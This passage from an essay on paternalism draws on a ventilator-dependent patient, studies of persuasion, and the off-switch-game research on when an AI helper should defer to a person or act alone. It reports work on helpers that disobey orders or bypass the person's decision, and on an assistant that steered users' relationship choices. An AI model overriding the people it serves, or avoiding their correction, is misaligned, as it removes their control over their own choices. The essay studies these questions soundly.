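| Prevent | Keep the ventilator on indefinitely | Good evidence on everything an override depends on, including her standing |

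She needs more evidence for the later responses mainly because Mr. R. has less chance to correct her. If she tells him something he already knows, he can say so. If she has misunderstood how he feels about the wedding, he can correct her while they argue. But if she is wrong to keep the ventilator on, he bears the consequences. This is also a reason to start with the least restrictive response that might work.

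The order is only a rough guide. A two-week delay means two more weeks of treatment he has refused, which is worse for him than one doctor declining to take part. Daily arguments might be worse than either. The best response also depends on the mistake. Information helps someone who has the facts wrong, but Mr. R. has them mostly right, so the intern will probably have to ask or argue.

### Declining to help

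Someone who declines to help with another person's choice decides only what she will do herself, whereas preventing the choice means deciding what the other person will do. Suppose a man writes a letter resigning from the job that pays for the boat he has been building for ten years. He asks his housemate to post it, and she thinks he is making a mistake. She can hand the letter back and leave him free to post it himself, but if she burns it and says she posted it, she stops him from resigning while he believes he has.

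She can hand the letter back without being right about the boat, because posting it was a favour. To justify burning it, she would have to be right about his goals and have some authority over his letters, which she doesn't have. Refusing to post it can still be paternalistic if she refuses because she thinks he can't run his own life, as with the woman in Shiffrin's example who won't help with the shelves. But even then, he loses only help that she didn't owe him.

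The difference between refusing to help and overriding a choice shrinks when nobody else can help. Mr. R. can't move his arms, so if every member of staff declines to disconnect the ventilator, together they have prevented him from carrying out his choice. Similarly, customers can go elsewhere if a city pharmacist won't sell a drug, but if the only pharmacist on an island refuses, nobody who lives there can buy it locally.

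The result of doing nothing also matters. If the housemate does nothing, the letter stays where it is, but if the intern does nothing, the ventilator keeps pushing air into Mr. R.'s lungs against his wishes. That is why the doctors in Ms B's case could decline to switch off her ventilator themselves, but the hospital had no right to keep treating her.

### When persuasion is paternalistic

Arguing with someone seems more respectful than stopping them. Cholbi notes that Mill's distinction between compulsion and persuasion suggests the view that paternalism is wrong because it influences people by means other than reasons. If that were the whole explanation, offering someone a good argument could never be paternalistic.

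Tsai (2014), in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism*, argues that rational persuasion can be paternalistic. In his cases, the speaker offers reasons because she distrusts the other person's ability to recognise or weigh what bears on their own good, she conveys this distrust, and she intrudes on something that is theirs to work out. For example, a woman mentions that she might move to another city, and that evening her brother sends her an accurate spreadsheet of rents, crime rates and train times. She had only begun to think about moving and would have looked these things up herself, but he sent it because he assumed that she wouldn't.

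Harter (2017), in *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect*, agrees with Tsai that giving someone reasons can be wrong. He takes Tsai to mean that it is wrong because it undermines the value of the person's life, but argues that it is wrong because it goes against the person's will. On Harter's view, the sister would have much less to complain about if she had asked for the spreadsheet, however little her brother thought of her judgement. If Mr. R. says he doesn't want to hear any more about the wedding, the intern wrongs him by continuing, even if she fully trusts his judgement. Bondy (2024) argues that if persuasion is paternalistic at all, it is the kind Croce studied, which aims to improve what someone knows.

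Deciding not to persuade someone can also be disrespectful. In *The Ethics of Persuasion*, Galley (2026) imagines David, a professor on his way to give a lecture about vaccine misinformation, who meets Rebecca, a pregnant waitress. She plans to refuse all vaccines for her child because she thinks the government has falsified the science. David knows the evidence well but keeps quiet because he decides she is incapable of weighing it. Galley thinks this is paternalistic, because David relies on his own low opinion of her competence and treats her as someone to manage rather than talk to. Galley argues that we have a defeasible moral obligation not to give up on persuading people for this reason. David should assume that Rebecca has made a mistake, such as trusting a bad source, rather than that she can't reason about vaccines at all.

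Rebecca's complaint seems fairly weak, since a stranger drinking coffee doesn't owe her a lecture, and her choice mainly affects her child. Mr. R. would have a stronger one, because he depends on the staff for information and can't leave the room to find it elsewhere. If the intern decides he is too upset to reason with and arranges a psychiatric assessment without saying anything to him, she is managing him in the way Galley describes.

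Galley replies that the disrespect in Tsai's examples of persuasion comes from things other than giving reasons. That seems right about the spreadsheet, which would have been welcome a month later if the brother had waited to be asked. Both philosophers object to distrust, so the intern can avoid most of the problem by asking Mr. R. whether he would like to know how other people have found life on a ventilator. She should also give him a chance to disagree, because Galley warns against an "authoritative air", in which a speaker gives reasons but won't hear a reply. A doctor standing over a man who can't move may have more of that air than she realises.

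### Whether Americans prefer informing to restricting

*Free to Fail?* (Bartling, Cappelen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether ordinary people would rather inform someone than take away the choice. In the first experiment, in August 2019, 8,004 Americans each made a decision about a stranger who was due a bonus. The stranger could have $4 for certain or an equal chance of $10 or nothing. He had misunderstood the odds and was going to gamble, but would have preferred the $4 had he understood them. The participants knew all this. Some could tell him the real odds, while others could only remove his choice and give him the $4. Either intervention would leave him with the $4.

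About 86 to 88 per cent of participants chose to inform him when they could, but only 30 to 34 per cent chose to restrict him. It made little difference whether he had miscalculated the odds or received the wrong information. Republicans and other participants made very similar decisions.

A second experiment gave similar results and added a group who had to choose the stranger's bonus for him. About 70 per cent gave him the $4. The rest gave him the gamble, though they knew he preferred the $4, perhaps because the gamble pays $5 on average. Bartling and colleagues estimate that 34 per cent of participants wanted to serve the stranger's own preferences without restricting his choice. Another 53 per cent cared only about how well he did, and about a third of these judged that by something other than his preferences. So some people who declined to restrict him did so because they thought the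 gamble was better for him, not to protect his freedom.

The experiment leaves out most of what makes real cases difficult. Participants knew what the stranger wanted and could expect the information to work. Those who preferred to inform him therefore gave up nothing. We don't know how many would have restricted someone who still misunderstood the true odds after hearing them, or who stood to lose far more than $4. In Ambuehl and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, participants often restricted people they could have advised.

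### A helper who is unsure what the person wants

Robotics researchers have asked when a helper should let someone else decide, and their answer applies to human helpers too. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot designed to do whatever is best for a person but uncertain what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

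The housemate has similar options. She can burn the resignation letter, leave it alone, or tell the man she thinks he should burn it and let him decide. Suppose that burning it has a 90 per cent chance of serving his goals, which would be worth 10 to him, and a 10 per cent chance of thwarting them, which would cost him 20. Leaving it alone counts as zero. Burning it without asking is then worth 7 on average:

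0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7

If he never makes mistakes, asking him is worth 9, because he will agree whenever burning the letter would serve his goals and refuse whenever it wouldn't. Asking is worth 2 more than acting because it avoids the bad cases. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person is perfectly rational, a helper who is unsure whether an action would be good or bad always gains by asking, even if she is very confident.

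People do make mistakes, however. If the man gives the wrong answer at a rate *e*, whether burning the letter would be good or bad for him, asking is worth less:

0.9 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.1 × 20 × *e* = 9 − 11*e*

This is more than 7 only if *e* is below 2/11, or about 18 per cent. If he errs more often than that, burning the letter without asking scores higher. But acting without asking is also disrespectful. If we subtract 3 for the disrespect, burning the letter is worth only 4, and asking is better as long as he errs less than about 45 per cent of the time.

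The answer also depends heavily on how likely the housemate is to be right. If she were right only 68 per cent of the time, like the relatives who predicted patients' choices, burning the letter would be worth just 0.4 even before counting the disrespect to him, and she should ask him unless he errs more than about 48 per cent of the time. Giving him information can also change the answer. If she is as reliable as first assumed and he would err 30 per cent of the time, asking is worth 5.7, which is less than burning the letter. But if she first tells him about a bonus due in March, and this cuts his error rate to 10 per cent, asking is worth 7.9.

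Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic picture of error, in which people are more likely to make mistakes when little is at stake. When the helper's belief about an action's value follows a bell curve, the advantage of asking, Δ, is:

Δ = σ² × *r* − |μ| × *c*

Here μ is the value the helper expects the action to have, and σ² measures how unsure she is. *r* is how sharply the person's chance of agreeing rises with the action's true value, and *c* is the chance that they go against her best guess. So a helper gains most from asking when she is very unsure and the person's answers closely follow what is good for them. If their answers were random, *r* would be zero and asking could only do harm.

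They give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car should not offer the toddler an off switch, because the destination is clear and a toddler would have little idea when to press it. They add that this reasoning would clearly not apply to an adult with a physical disability. Mr. R.'s paralysis is therefore no reason to expect more mistakes from him.

The intern worries about a pattern of error that their model leaves out. She thinks Mr. R. is most likely to go wrong about the choice that matters most, because it frightens him most. If she is right, the high stakes don't make his answer more reliable.

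In the model, a helper who is certain what the person wants also has no reason to consult anyone who might make a mistake, yet people are often overconfident about what others want, even a partner. A helper who is too unsure, however, keeps asking and is of little use, and *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the balance between the two as a fine one.

### What the sum leaves out

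The housemate might calculate that burning the letter would do more good than harm, but it is still his letter. Her lack of standing is hard to represent by subtracting 3 from the total, because a large enough benefit would outweigh any fixed deduction. Arneson might accept that, but Groll would say that she shouldn't be doing the calculation at all.

The 90 per cent is also only her own estimate, and if she has misread him, she may have overestimated his error rate for the same reason. If she thinks the boat is his deepest goal, for example, she will count every sign that he prefers to resign as a mistake. The calculation uses a single error rate for him, although he might wrongly refuse good suggestions more often than he wrongly accepts bad ones. Wrong refusals matter far more in this example, because the good outcome is so much more likely. The calculation leaves out later effects, too.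 Burning the letter would take away a chance for him to learn from his own decision, and if he found out, he might never trust her with anything again.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge another limit. In their model, the helper can learn what the person wants only from the person's decision. A helper with another source might do better to take the decision away from the person, consult that source and decide herself. A preference predictor trained on Mr. R.'s emails could be such a source, and someone who followed only the sum might consult it instead of him.

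### When the helper's picture is incomplete

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a helper that learns a person's goals from a series of orders. Each time, it can carry out the order or do what it thinks would serve the person better. They prove that if its model of the person is accurate, the best helper of this kind never does worse on average than one that always obeys, and does better if the person sometimes makes mistakes. A helper can eventually gain more by overruling someone who errs often, but it takes longer to learn what that person wants, because mistaken orders are poor evidence of their goals.

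A helper that sometimes disobeys can lose its advantage if it doesn't know about something the person cares about. It then mistakes sensible orders for errors and disobeys too often, and in simulations it sometimes did worse than a helper that always obeyed. Considering too many possible goals did much less harm. This made the helper more obedient at first, and it still learned what mattered in the end.

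A helper might not know that the driver dislikes the strap, and Mr. R. may have a similar reason that the intern doesn't know about. She would do better to start with a long list of things he might care about and shorten it as she talks to him.

Milli and colleagues also suggest how a helper can detect that it has failed to consider some of a person's goals. One common method infers the goals that would make the person's orders most likely. A helper using this method should nearly always agree with someone's first order, since almost any single order makes sense given some set of goals. If it often disagrees with first orders, it is probably missing a goal and should obey. In simulations where the helper was missing some goals, one that obeyed ten orders while making this check did better than one that acted on its own inferences from the start. By the same reasoning, an intern who often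 finds a new patient's first request irrational should suspect that she is overlooking something patients care about.

They conclude that helpers should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now designers should err on the side of obedience.

Later work has weakened some assumptions behind both models. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2025), Garber and colleagues find that when a person doesn't know everything the helper knows, the helper sometimes does best by acting without asking, even if the person reasons perfectly. A surgeon, for example, may know something mid-operation that she can't explain to the patient in time. Letting the person and the helper communicate a little never makes the best result worse, but it can make the helper defer less often. Some biases also leave no trace in a person's choices, as with Biechy and colleagues' gamblers,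 so a helper who only watches may be unable to learn the error rate that the sum requires.

### Rules for AI assistants

Developers of AI assistants have to write general rules for these situations. An assistant that only answers questions can't physically stop anyone, so the rules mostly concern when it should warn, argue or decline. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, though Claude may voice concerns. If someone wants help with a legal activity that endangers only themselves, Claude should weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally favour autonomy.

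OpenAI calls its rules the Model Spec. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2025 version, under which the assistant should try to prevent imminent physical harm, but without judging the situation or being "prescriptive about the solution". It should admit its lack of expertise, suggest precautions and give only generic advice. This rule limits how the assistant may help, while Anthropic's rule describes how to balance two values when they conflict.

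Limits on help can be too strict in an emergency. When Ahmed and colleagues had language models judge whether answers followed OpenAI's rule, the judges failed some answers for explaining how to perform CPR. Someone whose friend has stopped breathing wants to be told what to do, and respect for autonomy is no reason to give them a vague answer.

Neither rule covers the user who wants the assistant to decide. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. They looked for conversations that might lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values. By values they mean lasting principles rather than passing preferences, so they use an internal standard.

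Severe cases of each kind appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but they were more common when people discussed relationships and other personal matters. In some conversations, the assistant called a user's partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" and said what to do about the relationship, without helping the user work out what they valued. In others, people repeatedly asked what to say to someone they were dating, and the assistant wrote complete messages, emojis included, and told them how many hours to wait before sending them. Some users who sent messages the assistant had drafted later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

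Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, since they seldom knew what users valued or what they did next. A woman whom the assistant advised to leave her partner may have had good reason to leave. Users also rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm more favourably than average. They may have liked answers that would serve them badly later, or many may really do want someone else to decide. Such ratings, like patients' later approval of treatment, are weak evidence that the help served the person's goals.

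The advice to defer also has a problem in these conversations. The housemate gains by asking the man about his letter only if she learns something new from his answer. If he agrees to whatever she suggests, he will burn the letter whether or not that serves his goals, so asking him is worth 7, the same as acting alone. An assistant that defers to a user who keeps asking "what should I do?" is in the same position. It could ask what the user hopes will happen, or describe two options without recommending either, so that the answer comes from the user's own goals.

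In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) argue that AI systems should help people flourish as well as avoid harming them. They recognise that this could become paternalistic if a system steers everyone towards hidden values. They therefore ask who decides what the system should aim for, and distinguish "consented guidance" from "technocratic imposition". With consented guidance, users authorise a system to help them act on their own higher-order goals, and people who want a system that simply follows instructions can choose one. With technocratic imposition, somebody else sets or enforces those goals.

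Consent of this kind could give an assistant some of the standing that a Ulysses contract gives a doctor, but it would need similar limits. A man who asks an assistant to help him keep to his diet hasn't asked for its opinion of his marriage. If he tells it at midnight to stop mentioning the diet, it should stop unless he asked it beforehand to ignore such requests. It could then ask him the next morning whether he still wants its help.
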